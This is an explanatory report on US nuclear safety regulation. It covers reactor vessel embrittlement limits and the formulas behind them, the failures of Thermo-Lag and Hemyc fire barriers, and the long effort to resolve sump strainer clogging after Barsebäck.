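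The project expected to finish a major revision of the shroud guideline by the end of September 2026 and planned to ask for NRC approval because the changes were extensive. Its members wanted to use the new version as soon as possible, and Rosenwald and Palm said the project was considering a way to let them start while the NRC was still reviewing it.

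## How are embrittled reactor vessels kept within limits?

Plants can replace steam generators and cracked pipes, but the reactor vessel is "the only nonreplaceable component in a nuclear plant", according to the EPRI Journal. Neutrons from the core gradually make the vessel's steel more brittle. The NRC limits how brittle a PWR's vessel may become, and licensees must forecast whether their vessel will reach the limit before the license expires. The limit stems from a 1978 event at Rancho Seco, a PWR in California.

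### Sudden cooling under pressure

On March 20, 1978, Rancho Seco lost power to some of its instruments, and the reactor shut down. Operators restarted the main feedwater pumps and the emergency cooling system came on, and the two systems together removed heat far too fast. The NRC's *Rancho Seco Cooldown Incident of 3/20/78* records that the primary water cooled from 590 to 285°F in one hour. At its coldest, 280°F, the water was at a pressure of about 2,000 pounds per square inch (psi), 600 psi above the plant's limit for that temperature. Just below 280°F the limit dropped to 550 psi, so with a slightly slower response the pressure would have exceeded it by 1,450 psi.

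Engineers call this combination pressurized thermal shock. Cold water shrinks the inner surface of the vessel wall while the steel behind it is still hot, which puts the surface under tension, and the pressure adds to that tension. A small crack there that tough steel could tolerate may run through the wall if the steel is brittle, and the emergency cooling systems are not designed to keep a core covered in a broken vessel. BWRs are less exposed because their water is boiling, so the pressure falls as the water cools.

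The NRC's reviewers concluded that the event had not damaged Rancho Seco's vessel, but only because the plant was so new. As a reactor runs, neutrons knock atoms in the vessel's steel out of place. These defects, along with tiny clusters of copper atoms that form during irradiation, make the steel harder to stretch, so it stays brittle up to a higher temperature. Nickel makes the effect worse. Some older welds contain a lot of copper because manufacturers coated the welding wire with it to prevent rust.

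The reviewers urged the agency to look promptly at other plants. In *Board Notification*, Novak (1981) described preliminary results from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which predicted that a similar event would break the vessel at Oconee 1 in South Carolina. *Integrity of PWR pressure vessels during overcooling transients*, an Oak Ridge paper, reported that some vessels might become this vulnerable within a few years, although the researchers were still checking whether their model was too pessimistic.

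In December 1981 the NRC classified the problem as an unresolved safety issue, A-49. The commissioners approved a rule, 10 CFR 50.61, in July 1985, and the NRC's *Item A-49* lists the issue as resolved. The rule limits the brittleness of the steel but can't prevent sudden cooling. Rancho Seco overcooled again in December 1985, after another loss of power to its control system.

### The limit and the formula

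Engineers track brittleness with a reference temperature, which is roughly the temperature at which the steel changes from brittle to tough as it warms. Irradiation raises it. Under 50.61, the screening limit is 270°F for plates, forgings and axial welds, which run up the side of the vessel, and 300°F for circumferential welds, which run around it. Pressure creates about twice as much stress around a cylinder's circumference as along its length, so it pulls harder on a crack in an axial weld.

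Licensees calculate the reference temperature for each piece of steel and each weld near the core:

reference temperature = initial value + shift + margin

shift = CF × f^(0.28 − 0.10 log f)

- CF, the chemistry factor, comes from a table of copper and nickel contents.
- f is the neutron dose at the vessel's inner surface when the license expires, in units of 10¹⁹ neutrons per square centimeter.
- The margin allows for uncertainty in the other terms.

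A hypothetical axial weld with 0.26% copper and 0.60% nickel has a CF of 180°F, according to the table in the eCFR's *Fracture toughness requirements for protection against pressurized thermal shock events*. If f is 2, its logarithm is about 0.30, so the exponent is about 0.25, and 2 to that power is about 1.19. The shift is therefore about 214°F. With an initial value of −56°F, the rule's generic figure for several types of weld, and a margin of 66°F, the reference temperature is −56 + 214 + 66 = 224°F, which is 46°F below the limit.

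The result depends heavily on the weld's chemistry, as the same calculation shows for other compositions:

| Copper and nickel | CF | Shift | Reference temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% and 0.60% | 68°F | 81°F | 91°F |
| 0.26% and 0.60% | 180°F | 214°F | 224°F |
| Unknown, so assumed to be 0.35% and 1.00% | 272°F | 323°F | 333°F |

The last row uses the values a licensee must assume if it has no measurements, specifications or other justified estimate. A plant with poor records could therefore fail the test even if its steel were sound.

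If a vessel is forecast to exceed the limit, the licensee must take any reasonably practicable steps to reduce the number of neutrons reaching its wall, such as putting used fuel at the edge of the core. If these steps won't be enough, the licensee must send the NRC a safety analysis at least three years before the vessel reaches the limit. The NRC can then allow the plant to keep operating, with modifications if necessary. The licensee may also anneal the vessel, which means heating it to restore some of its toughness.

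The NRC had no comparable forecast for the cracks in BWR pipes and shrouds, so it had to react to whatever inspectors found. Embrittlement affects every vessel, but it is gradual and measurable, and the limit was in place before most vessels came near it. Licensees and the NRC can therefore argue about remedies while a plant is still within the limit. This depends on accurate forecasts, so plants have to check them against real steel.

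### Samples inside the reactor

Surveillance capsules hold small specimens of vessel steel. Plants usually place them closer to the core than the vessel wall is, so the specimens age faster than the vessel. The licensee periodically removes a capsule, and a laboratory breaks its specimens at different temperatures with a swinging pendulum. The shift is the rise in the temperature at which a specimen absorbs 30 foot-pounds of energy as it breaks.

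If the results meet the rule's credibility tests, the licensee must use them to calculate its own CF instead of using the table's. The tests require, for example, that the capsule contain the materials that limit the vessel's life and that its temperature was within 25°F of the wall's. Credible data also halve the uncertainty the licensee must assume in the shift. If capsules confirmed the CF of 180°F for the invented weld, its margin would fall from 66 to 44°F and its reference temperature to 202°F. But the data can show that the steel is more brittle than the table implies.

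### Yankee Rowe

Yankee Rowe, a small PWR in Massachusetts, had run since 1961 and was to be the first PWR to apply for a renewed license, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Yankee Rowe and Reactor Vessel Safety*. In August 1990, NRC staff judged that the plant could run safely until early 1992. The Union of Concerned Scientists and a regional group challenged that conclusion in June 1991. In July, the NRC still assured a local resident that the vessel provided adequate protection.

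The NRC (1991) announced that by October 1 its staff were ready to recommend a shutdown because of uncertainties about the vessel, and that the owner had shut the plant down voluntarily. The owner first planned inspections, sampling and irradiation tests, but in February 1992 it closed the plant permanently. EBSCO's *Yankee Rowe Nuclear Plant Is Shut Down* puts the cost of the required tests and repairs at nearly $23 million. The owner's website, Yankee Rowe, says the plant was no longer economically viable. These accounts are compatible, since a small plant had less income to pay for the work.

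The NRC's *Reactor Vessel Structural Integrity, 10 CFR 50.54(f)* (1992), also known as Generic Letter 92-01, sets out what was wrong with the owner's case:

- The owner had ended its surveillance program in 1965, and its specimens had included no welds.
- Nobody knew what the vessel's welds contained, so the owner assumed that they matched those of a reactor in Belgium.
- The vessel ran at 454 to 520°F, while the formula assumed about 550°F. Steel becomes more brittle when irradiated at lower temperatures, and the owner had not allowed enough for this.
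- The specimens it did have showed more embrittlement than the formula predicted, even after allowing for two standard deviations of error.

The NRC concluded that the vessel might already have exceeded the limit. The owner could not show that the vessel was safe, although the NRC had not proved it unsafe.

The staff worried that other licensees had similar gaps, so the letter went to every other plant. It required replies under oath within 120 days, and the NRC estimated that each would take 200 hours of work. Licensees had to report their surveillance results, their steel's composition and the "heat numbers" that identify each batch of steel or welding wire.

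These numbers made it possible to pool data. If two vessels contain wire from the same batch, a measurement at one plant can correct the estimate at the other. The rule now normally takes the average for a batch of wire as the best estimate of a weld's copper and nickel. Pooling works only if plants kept the numbers, and Yankee Rowe's owner could not supply them for the plant's welds.

### A second set of limits

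Some vessels were later on course to approach the 50.61 limits, and the NRC studied the risk again. Its analysts estimated how often different events would cool a vessel suddenly, what temperatures and pressures would follow, and how likely an existing flaw was to grow through the wall. They used more realistic flaw sizes than the earlier work and gave operators more credit for stopping an event. They found the risk was much lower than the NRC had estimated in the 1980s, according to the Federal Register's *Alternate Fracture Toughness Requirements for Protection Against Pressurized Thermal Shock Events* (2010).

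The resulting rule, 50.61a, gives owners of older PWRs a voluntary alternative with generally less restrictive temperature limits. Owners who use it must examine their vessels for flaws, because the lower risk estimate depends on large flaws being rare.

The NRC relaxed the temperature limits as plants approached them, but it used a stricter target for risk in the new rule. The old 270°F limit corresponded to an estimated 5 through-wall cracks per million reactor-years, while the new limits allow 1 per million. The temperature limits could rise because the analysts had a better estimate of the danger at each temperature. The rule also requires plants to look for flaws, which tests one of the analysts' main assumptions at each plant.

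### When the formula is wrong

The shift formula dates from the mid-1980s, when engineers had little data from heavily irradiated steel. In *Impacts of Embrittlement on Reactor Pressure Vessel Integrity from a Risk-Informed Perspective*, Rudland, Hiser and colleagues (2022) reported that the formula begins to underestimate embrittlement at an f of about 3, and that the error becomes statistically significant at about 6. Over 80 years of operation, 60% of US PWRs will exceed an f of 3 and 25% will exceed 6. The evidence is clear for plates and forgings, but there is too little data to judge welds.

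The invented weld shows how this could matter. At an f of 6, the formula gives 269°F, 1°F below the limit. A plate with the same calculated value would probably exceed the limit in reality.

Licensees have also been postponing the capsule tests that could reveal the error. Some planned only one more test, at the dose their vessel would reach after 80 years, regardless of how long ago the last one was. NRC rules did not require that test.

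Rudland and colleagues at the NRC used a newer formula to recalculate the embrittlement of about 200 materials at 21 reactors. The estimate for the most limiting material at each plant rose by at most about 60°F. The risk from thermal shock was still small; the highest estimate after 80 years was less than 2 cracks through the wall per billion reactor-years.

They were less confident about routine operation. Plants use the same formula to set pressure limits for heating up and cooling down, so if it underestimates embrittlement, those limits can be too loose. In one simulation, a PWR with a deep crack cooled at the fastest rate its limits allowed, and the chance of vessel failure passed one in a million once the formula was about 20°F too low. Real cooldowns are usually gentler, but if a plant had tested only lightly irradiated specimens, its error could exceed 150°F by 80 years, and its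 risk could then exceed one in a million per year. Rudland and colleagues had no evidence that any plant had reached that point, but they warned that a poor formula and fewer tests were together eroding the safety margin.

In March 2022 the staff proposed a rule to require more testing and correct the formula for heavily irradiated vessels. Plants with enough capsule data, or with a projected f below about 3, would not have to change anything, according to the NRC's *RPV Embrittlement* slides. Chairman Hanson approved the plan that October (*Chairman Hanson's Comments on SECY-22-0019*, 2022), but the last vote in the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2025) is from July 2025, 40 months after the proposal.

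The commissioners told the staff not to tie licensees to a single formula. They also asked whether artificial intelligence could help analyze existing data to supplement future samples. According to *Reactor Pressure Vessel Embrittlement Rulemaking* (Poehler, 2026), the staff published their preliminary ideas in June 2026, but the rule had no schedule. An industry program should supply 27 more measurements from heavily irradiated steel after 2028.

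### Licenses for 100 years

The NRC may grant much longer license renewals before it has corrected the formula. Initial licenses last up to 40 years, and each renewal adds up to 20. Twenty-five reactors already have permission to run for 80 years, according to Joule Post's *25 US Nuclear Reactors Now Hold 80-Year Licenses After 16 Won Approval* (2026). The NRC proposed renewals of up to 40 years in its July 2026 package of licensing changes. A reactor with a 60-year license could then get permission to run for 100.

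According to Power Magazine, the NRC argues that Congress chose the original 40-year term for antitrust and financial reasons and that licensees are "effectively detecting and resolving aging issues in a timely manner". The first point is sound, but it doesn't show that a vessel will last 100 years. The second is hard to reconcile with the postponed capsule tests. Half of US PWRs would exceed an f of 6 within 100 years, twice the share that would do so within 80.

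A longer license might help a licensee discover a problem sooner, because 50.61 requires a forecast to the license's expiration date, which would be 40 years away. But the forecast would rely on the formula at the doses where it is least accurate, and licensees might postpone their last capsule test again to match the later date.

The proposal would also replace two renewal reviews with one. Licensees would still have to update their forecasts whenever the projected values changed significantly, but a licensee that isn't testing its vessel's steel may not know of a change. The NRC could reduce this problem by finishing the embrittlement rule first, or by making capsule tests at set intervals a condition of any 40-year renewal.

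## What happened when a fire barrier used across the fleet failed its tests?

Many plants wrapped electrical cables in a material called Thermo-Lag 330-1 to protect them from fire. They had much weaker evidence for it than for the vessel embrittlement formula, which they check against samples of irradiated steel. More than half of the material's known fire tests had taken place at the manufacturer's site. In new tests in 1992, some barriers rated for one hour failed in less than half an hour. Some plants had until 2000 to finish their repairs, with patrols compensating for the suspect barriers in the meantime.

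### Why plants wrap cables

A reactor has at least two sets of equipment, called trains, for shutting down safely, but one fire can disable both trains if it burns the cables of each. On March 22, 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at Browns Ferry, a BWR plant in Alabama, set fire to the foam sealant around some cables. The fire disabled the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor, and operators had to use other pumps to keep its core covered with water.

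When several licensees refused to adopt parts of the NRC's new fire guidance, the agency wrote a rule, Appendix R to 10 CFR Part 50, which took effect in February 1981. It requires plants to keep one train free of fire damage. Where the cables of both trains run through the same area, a licensee can separate them with a three-hour barrier, or enclose one train in a one-hour barrier and install automatic fire detection and suppression.

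To rate a barrier, a laboratory builds a specimen and heats it in a furnace that follows a standard temperature curve. The side away from the fire may warm by no more than 250°F, to about 325°F. Cables begin to degrade at about 450°F. The specimen has to match the barrier in the plant, because a different joint or fastener can change the result.

### Forty-nine tests

Thermal Science, Inc. (TSI), of St. Louis, began selling Thermo-Lag to nuclear plants in the early 1980s. Heat turns part of the material to gas, and this change absorbs energy that would otherwise reach the cables. Workers could spray it on, but most plants used ready-made panels and curved sections, which they fastened with steel bands or wires and sealed at the joints with a paste of the same material.

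Monticello in Minnesota had wrapped only two conduits (metal tubes that carry cables), while Comanche Peak 1 in Texas had more than 20,000 square feet of Thermo-Lag. In 1996 a watchdog group reported that 80 of the country's 110 operating reactors had yet to replace it, in the Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*

An NRC team searching for the evidence behind the ratings listed 49 fire tests from 1981 to 1990 (Miraglia, Plisco and West, 1992, *Final Report of the Special Review Team for the Review of Thermo-Lag*). The NRC had reviewed four of them when it licensed plants and had accepted three, one of them for conduits only. All three accepted tests used sprayed specimens, which have no joints, but hardly any plant installed the sprayed version.

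Many of the other tests were poor matches too. Plants had wrapped cable trays (open metal racks) up to 36 inches wide, but only four tests used trays wider than 14 inches. One fire wall test used a section of nine square feet, although the standard requires at least 100. TSI said the material needed 30 days to cure, but one specimen went into the furnace nine days after workers built it.

As early as 1987, inspectors at WNP-2, a plant in Washington State, found that the licensee had installed Thermo-Lag improperly and in untested arrangements. The licensee's preliminary tests suggested that its one-hour barriers might last only 32 to 50 minutes. The licensee replaced some barriers and retested others. The NRC did not begin reviewing Thermo-Lag across the fleet until 1991.

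### River Bend

Gulf States Utilities, the owner of River Bend in Louisiana, reported installation problems in April 1989. That October it paid the Southwest Research Institute to test a 30-inch cable tray inside a barrier rated for three hours. The tray overheated within 60 minutes and collapsed in less than 90.

TSI argued that hot gas had entered through a seam on the tray's support, where Thermo-Lag met another company's product. Miraglia and colleagues checked the temperature records and found that a sensor farther from the seam had overheated before a closer one showed any sign of hot gas. They concluded that the Thermo-Lag around the tray had failed independently of the seam.

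The utility told the NRC about the failed test in December 1989. The agency received separate allegations about Thermo-Lag in February 1991 and formed the review team that June. It first warned all plants of the failure in *Information Notice No. 91-47* (1991), more than 21 months after the test.

In its final report of April 1992, the team called the fire ratings "indeterminate" but considered the safety significance low, because most areas of a plant contain little combustible material and have other fire protection, and because the barriers would give some protection even if they fell short of their ratings.

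### The tests of 1992

Texas Utilities, which owned Comanche Peak, then had plant workers build copies of its barriers from stock materials, and tested them. In the first series of tests, in June, the workers had covered the metal supports with two layers of Thermo-Lag. The second series, in August, was more realistic because they insulated only nine inches of each support, as in the plant. The NRC separately had the National Institute of Standards and Technology test small flat panels to find out how the material behaved without joints.

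| Test | Rating | Time to pass 325°F | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-inch tray, June 18 | 1 hour | Stayed below | Passed |
| 30-inch tray, June 19 | 1 hour | 25 minutes | Joint fully separated at 41 minutes; circuit failed |
| 24-inch tray with a branch, August 20 | 1 hour | 47 minutes | Five joints or seams opened |
| 30-inch tray, August 21 | 1 hour | 30 minutes | Cables reached about 700°F |
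| Panel facing the recommended way, July 15 | 1 hour | 22 minutes | Burned through at 46 minutes |
| Panel facing the other way, August 6 | 1 hour | 34 minutes | Did not burn through |
| Panel with its wire mesh held at the edges, July 17 | 3 hours | 2 hours 20 minutes | Did not burn through |
| Panel with its mesh trimmed on the fire side, August 5 | 3 hours | 45 minutes | Burned through at 1 hour 20 minutes |

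The narrow tray and a 5-inch conduit did well in June, so the problem at first seemed to depend on size. But in August every conduit design overheated except a three-quarter-inch one with an extra layer of Thermo-Lag. The damage was worst where joints and seams had opened.

The panel tests showed that the material could also fail without a joint. On July 15, the side away from the fire reached 1,716°F, hotter than the furnace, because the Thermo-Lag was burning. The same kind of panel did better when technicians installed it the opposite way from TSI's instructions. In its account of the August tests, the NRC (1992) acknowledged that tests of small flat panels were not definitive, but it concluded that licensees should treat a Thermo-Lag barrier as inoperable unless it had passed a test that applied to their own plant.

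### Cables that ran too hot

The wrap also caused a problem when there was no fire. Current heats a cable, and insulation traps the heat, so engineers must lower the maximum current for a wrapped cable by a percentage called the derating factor. The correct percentage for Thermo-Lag was in doubt, according to the NRC's *Thermo-Lag 330-1 Fire Barriers (Generic Letter 92-08)* (1992). TSI's reports from 1981 to 1985 gave 5 to 12% for one-hour barriers on cable trays. In 1986 Underwriters Laboratories measured 28%, and TSI passed that figure on to its customers and the NRC, although two utilities had no record of receiving it. The laboratory also repeated its comparison test with more time for the temperature to settle, which raised the figure to 36%. It gave this result to TSI, but the NRC and the licensees never received it.

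Suppose a cable can safely carry 100 amps unwrapped. A designer who allows for a 12% reduction once it is wrapped will let it carry 88 amps, but if the true reduction is 36%, the limit is 64. Heating rises with the square of the current, so at 88 amps the cable produces about 1.9 times as much heat as it should, and its insulation will probably age too fast. The laboratories had used different test arrangements, so the NRC cautioned against comparing their figures directly.

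This defect also limited how plants could repair the first one. A thicker barrier resists fire longer but traps more heat. The owner of WNP-2 told Miraglia and colleagues that its cables had no margin for a larger reduction.

### Bulletins and fire watches

Five days after the 30-inch tray failed, the NRC (1992) issued Bulletin 92-01. The agency asked licensees to find any Thermo-Lag that protected shutdown equipment on small conduits or trays wider than 14 inches, and to take the measures their licenses specified for a fire barrier that did not work. Licensees had 30 days to reply. A week after the last August test, the NRC issued a supplement that extended the request to conduits and trays of every size, as well as walls, ceilings and equipment enclosures. It used the compliance exception to the backfit rule because plants were already required to have working barriers.

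In most places the interim measure was a fire watch, a person who patrols an area or stays in it to look for fire. Generic Letter 92-08 followed in December and gave licensees 120 days to state under oath whether valid tests supported their barriers and derating factors, and whether the barriers in the plant matched the specimens tested.

By then the NRC's inspector general had criticized the agency's original acceptance of Thermo-Lag and its slow response to later warnings. The head of the NRC's reactor office accepted the findings after a preliminary review. *Planned Actions to Address the Issues from the Office of Inspector General's Report* (Murley, 1992) listed "shallow reviews", poor follow-up and weak management involvement in fire protection.

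### Who had written the test reports

TSI had presented 28 of the 49 tests as the work of Industrial Testing Laboratories, a St. Louis company. In October 1991 TSI's president told NRC staff that the laboratory was "very independent". Two months later, inspectors found that TSI had built the specimens, run the tests and written the reports on the laboratory's stationery. The laboratory's representative had mainly watched the data collection.

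A grand jury indicted TSI and its president, but a trial jury acquitted both of all charges in August 1995. The NRC then imposed $900,000 in civil penalties, which do not require a criminal conviction, for nine violations involving inaccurate or incomplete statements (Travers, 1999, *EA-95-009*). TSI denied all nine and disputed the agency's power to fine a company that held no NRC license. The two sides settled for $300,000 in December 1999, according to the NRC's *Thermal Science Agrees to $300,000 Settlement with Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1999).

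A licensee had to check how a test specimen was built as well as who had tested it. Another company, Construction Technology Laboratories, reported that three barriers on 30-inch trays had passed. Miraglia and colleagues found that those specimens had extra mesh over the joints and additional steel bands, which TSI's installation manual did not specify and which were not typical of the barriers they saw at plants. Several licensees had justified barriers made from panels with reports of the same few tests on sprayed specimens, so their agreement added no evidence.

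### Eight years of repairs

In 1998 the NRC issued orders that made several licensees' repair schedules binding. The NRC (1998) announcement for Crystal River 3 in Florida said that Sam Collins, who then headed the reactor office, was concerned that some schedules were "too tenuous or too protracted". The deadlines were spring 1999 for WNP-2, October 1999 for Peach Bottom, the end of April 2000 for Susquehanna in Pennsylvania and June 30, 2000 for Crystal River 3. Plants that waited until the last of these dates could have relied on fire watches for eight years.

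Repairs varied because each plant had different cables, rooms and equipment. Licensees could add material to a barrier, replace it, reroute cables or show by analysis that the plant did not need the barrier.

Critics objected to the long reliance on patrols. The Project on Government Oversight pointed out that a fire watch can spot a fire but cannot slow it down. Paul Gunter of the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, a group that opposes nuclear power, warned that smoke, flames or radiation could keep people out. Gunter's group cited an NRC study's estimate that a typical plant would have two or three significant fires during its life. If that applies to each reactor over 40 years, 80 reactors would have four to six such fires a year, although many would start far from any Thermo-Lag.

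Murley argued in 1992 that fire watches and the plants' other protection were adequate until the NRC and licensees resolved the problem. That is reasonable for an area with working detectors and sprinklers, where a patrol adds another chance to catch a fire early. It is much less convincing where the NRC, trusting the barrier, had excused a plant from installing detectors or sprinklers. Miraglia and colleagues had ranked those areas as the most at risk. The argument also weakened as the delay grew to eight years, because it was a case for a short delay.

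### A different test of success

Under Appendix R, a licensee whose fire barrier lasted 40 minutes instead of the required hour generally had to correct the deficiency or obtain an exemption. Since 2004 the NRC has also let licensees adopt NFPA 805, a 2001 standard from the National Fire Protection Association. Licensees that use it can calculate which fires are plausible in a room and how much risk the weaker barrier adds.

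Suppose a serious fire starts in a room once in 1,000 years. A one-hour barrier would let 1% of such fires damage the protected cables, and a 40-minute barrier would let 3%. If 1% of the fires that damage the cables lead to core damage, the weaker barrier adds 0.001 × 0.02 × 0.01, or 1 in 5 million per year, to the reactor's CDF. The licensee may be able to leave it in place if the plant also keeps enough safety margin and other layers of fire protection.

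This approach directs money toward the rooms where a fire would matter most. It also makes more of a plant's safety case depend on estimates, including how long the barrier lasts in a fire. If a supplier's test overstates that time, the calculated risk will be too low.

### The same problem with Hemyc

After Thermo-Lag failed, the NRC looked at other barriers, including Hemyc, an insulating mat that plants used as a one-hour wrap. In 1993 the National Institute of Standards and Technology included Hemyc in small-scale tests, which found no serious problem, but the specimens were too small to show that a full-size wrap shrinks in a fire. The NRC issued notices about several other products but none about Hemyc, according to its *Overview of Fire Barriers*.

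In November 1999, inspectors at Shearon Harris in North Carolina found that the licensee's tests of the Hemyc fire barrier did not meet criteria the NRC had clarified in 1994. The agency asked the industry to lead work on a solution, but the industry declined. The NRC then ran its own tests from 2001 to 2005, finishing twelve years after the small-scale tests. In the arrangements tested, Hemyc did not last for its rated time.

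Generic Letter 2006-03 required licensees to deal with Hemyc and a related three-hour wrap called MT. The NRC had accepted all the replies by the end of 2007 and left the remaining commitments to its normal inspections. An NRC fact sheet lists both Hemyc and Thermo-Lag among the common cable barriers still in use at nuclear plants.

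## Why did clogged sump strainers take four decades to resolve?

The NRC made clogged sump strainers an unresolved safety issue in January 1979 and declared it resolved in 1985, but its early research had missed how badly a mixture of fibers and fine particles could block the flow of water. An accident in Sweden in 1992 exposed the mistake, and the NRC did not close the issue again until July 2019. US PWRs had much larger strainers by 2008, so most of the following decade went into proving that they were good enough.

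### From a broken pipe to a failing pump

After a large LOCA in a PWR, the emergency pumps empty their storage tank and begin to recirculate water from the containment sump. A strainer over the intake keeps debris out of the pumps and the core. The NRC's *Knowledge Base Report on Emergency Core Cooling Sump Performance* describes how it can clog:

1. The jet from the broken pipe shreds insulation and knocks loose paint and concrete dust. Engineers call the region it damages the zone of influence. Most of this debris forms within about 40 seconds.
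2. The jet blows much of the debris upward, and the containment sprays wash some of it down to the floor.
3. When the pumps start to draw from the sump, the flow pulls debris onto the strainer, where it builds up into a bed.
4. The bed resists the flow, so the pressure at the pump's inlet falls. If it falls too far, vapor bubbles form in the pump. This is called cavitation, and it can stop the pump from delivering enough water.

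A partly submerged strainer can fail in another way, because only the depth of the pool pushes water through it. If four feet of the screen are under water, a debris bed that causes a pressure drop of about two feet of water will keep the pump from getting enough water.

The makeup of the debris bed affects pressure loss more than its size does. Fibers alone form a fairly open mat, and fine particles alone can slip through the strainer's holes. But when fibers lie across the holes, they catch the particles, which pack into a dense layer. In tests, the pressure loss grew as much as 100-fold as the mass of particles rose from zero to about 20 times the mass of fiber. For a fixed amount of particles, a little fiber can cause a greater loss than a lot, because a thick mat holds the particles farther apart.

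A bed of fiber an eighth of an inch thick, or less, can be enough to clog a strainer, according to the NRC's *Evaluation of Generic Safety Issue-191 Closure Options*. On a strainer of 100 square feet, an eighth of an inch is about one cubic foot of fiber. A typical pressurized water reactor has about 7,500 cubic feet of insulation on or near its primary pipes, although not all of it is fibrous.

### The first closure

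Most US plants got their licenses under a 1974 NRC guide that let designers assume debris would block half of the sump screen and leave the rest clear. However, a thin bed of debris can cover the whole screen.

For issue A-43, the NRC surveyed the insulation at 19 plants and tested how jets damage it. Jets caused damage up to about seven pipe diameters away, and water moving at only 0.2 feet per second could carry the shredded insulation. An early staff package proposed a backfit at every operating reactor. The final analysis did not support one, partly because the danger depended so much on each plant's layout and insulation.

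In Generic Letter 85-22, issued in December 1985, the NRC concluded that a plant-specific assessment should replace the 50% assumption, but it applied this only to new plants. Owners of operating plants were to consider the new guidance when they changed their insulation. Most existing strainers were based on the 50% assumption, and the NRC left them in service after rejecting it. The NRC had also missed the effect of particles, so it underestimated the risk of keeping those strainers.

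Other countries relied on the same guide. European tests in the late 1970s had indicated that the guide was inadequate, according to *The CSNI/PWG-1 international task group on ECCS reliability*, a conference paper on a later international review. Swedish plant owners nevertheless calculated that their strainers would not clog in the first ten hours after a LOCA. They added pressure monitors and a way to flush the strainers by reversing the flow at older plants with small strainers.

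### Barsebäck

On July 28, 1992, a safety valve opened by mistake at Barsebäck 2, a Swedish BWR that was restarting after its annual shutdown and was at no more than 2% power. Steam from the valve stripped 440 pounds of mineral wool from nearby equipment, and about half of it washed into the suppression pool, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 92-71* (1992). In a BWR, this pool supplies water to the emergency pumps.

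The plant's safety report had allowed for at most 0.3 cubic meters of insulation in the pool. *KKL-Specific ECCS Strainer Plugging Analysis* (Yang, 1993), a study for a Swiss plant, puts the actual amount at about 2 cubic meters. Soon after 6:48, an alarm signaled a high pressure drop across one strainer, followed at 6:52 by an alarm for a second. At 7:36 the operators stopped two spray pumps that showed signs of cavitation. They flushed the strainers at 8:07 and shut the reactor down safely.

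The strainers had clogged in little more than an hour instead of ten. Yang reported that a later analysis found they might clog within 20 minutes of a complete break in a large pipe. The Swedish regulator kept Barsebäck 2 and four similar reactors shut until their owners solved the problem. Its reasoning, reproduced by Laka, a Dutch archive on nuclear power, was that operators would have too little time to flush the strainers reliably after a major break at full power. All Swedish plants later installed larger strainers, according to *Fibre Clogging in Nuclear Power Plants* (2020), a report by SSM, the country's current regulator.

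The NRC sent its notice to US licensees two months after the accident, adding that it was reevaluating its earlier decision not to require changes.

### Larger strainers for BWRs

US plants also had warnings of the problem. In May 1992, inspectors at Perry, a BWR in Ohio, found strainers that had clogged and bent out of shape. It happened again in March 1993, when glass fibers from temporary filters caught corrosion products and dirt. No pipe had broken in either case. In September 1995, a relief valve opened at Limerick 1 in Pennsylvania while the reactor was at full power. A thin mat of fibers and sludge covered a strainer, and the pump drawing water through it showed signs of cavitation.

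NRC researchers modeled a complete break at each weld in the main pipes of one BWR. In the model, almost every break clogged the strainers badly enough to threaten the pumps. The researchers estimated that such a break would happen about once in 6,300 years at that reactor.

The NRC began with limited requests. In May 1993 it asked licensees to remove temporary fibrous material from their containments. Three years later, in Bulletin 96-03, it asked BWR licensees to make sure that emergency cooling would work despite debris. The licensees installed larger strainers, and the NRC considered the BWR problem resolved in 2001. But by 2014, newer research on PWRs had raised further questions about the BWR strainers, and the NRC and the BWR Owners Group were considering whether the strainers needed more changes.

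### Reopening the question for PWRs

The BWR research showed that a broken pipe could produce more and finer debris than the NRC had assumed in 1985. In September 1996 the agency opened a new issue for PWRs, GSI-191, which it later ranked HIGH. Also in 1996, workers removed five 55-gallon drums of sludge from the sump at Haddam Neck in Connecticut. Workers had removed six drums from the same sump in 1975.

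Reopening the issue was awkward because the NRC had told PWR owners in 1985 that they did not have to change anything. But 10 CFR 50.46 already required plants to keep the core cool for as long as necessary after a LOCA. The NRC could ask owners whether their plants complied and, if they did not, require changes under the compliance exception to the backfit rule. Its case was stronger than the one it later lost over Byron and Braidwood, because it had learned facts about debris that nobody knew when it approved the strainers.

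Los Alamos National Laboratory first studied whether sump clogging was a plausible concern. Its researchers built 69 cases to represent the 69 operating PWRs, using approximate data on each plant's insulation, sump and pumps. They reported in 2001 that the concern was credible, but the data were too rough to show which plants were vulnerable. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About PWR Sump Performance* explains that the assessment was generic, so each plant still needed its own evaluation.

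In June 2003 the NRC issued Bulletin 2003-01, which asked PWR licensees to confirm that they complied with the rule or describe their interim measures. They replied with interim measures and steps operators could take if a strainer began to clog. The Union of Concerned Scientists objected in *Regulatory Malpractice* (2003) that a plant that breaks a safety rule does not provide adequate protection, and that the NRC may not stop enforcing a rule without public notice and comment.

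The group was right that the rule applied, but nobody yet had a reliable way to tell which plants broke it. Strict enforcement would have meant closing plants on suspicion. Sweden had done this with five reactors after a strainer clogged at one of them. The NRC had 69 reactors to consider, and none of their strainers had clogged in a LOCA.

### Installing first and testing later

In Generic Letter 2004-02, issued in September 2004, the NRC asked every PWR licensee to analyze its strainers and complete any corrections by the end of 2007. Ginna, in New York State, replaced about 110 square feet of screen with 4,087 square feet of strainer, according to the NRC's *R.E. Ginna Nuclear Power Plant* (2021). Covering the new strainer with an eighth-inch bed of fiber would take about 43 cubic feet of fiber, compared with just over one cubic foot for the old screen.

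A larger area also slows the water. If a strainer has ten times the area, the same fiber forms a bed a tenth as thick, and the water moves through it at a tenth of the speed. The pressure loss across a simple fiber bed is roughly proportional to both, so it falls to about a hundredth, though mixed beds are less predictable.

Lehning (2008) reported for the NRC in *ECCS Strainer Blockage* that every PWR had a significantly larger strainer by October 2008. About 24 of the 69 reactors had extensions, mostly to finish tests, analyses or other modifications. The NRC staff expected to settle the technical questions by December 2009.

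The NRC's *Background Discussion and Technical Issues*, a 2012 paper for the commissioners, acknowledges that licensees had often changed their plants before anyone had tested whether the changes were sufficient, because the NRC had encouraged them to act quickly. The NRC's push for quick action is hard to fault on safety grounds, since a larger strainer reduces the danger whatever later tests find. But licensees were left trying to prove that equipment they had already bought was adequate, while tests kept revealing new problems.

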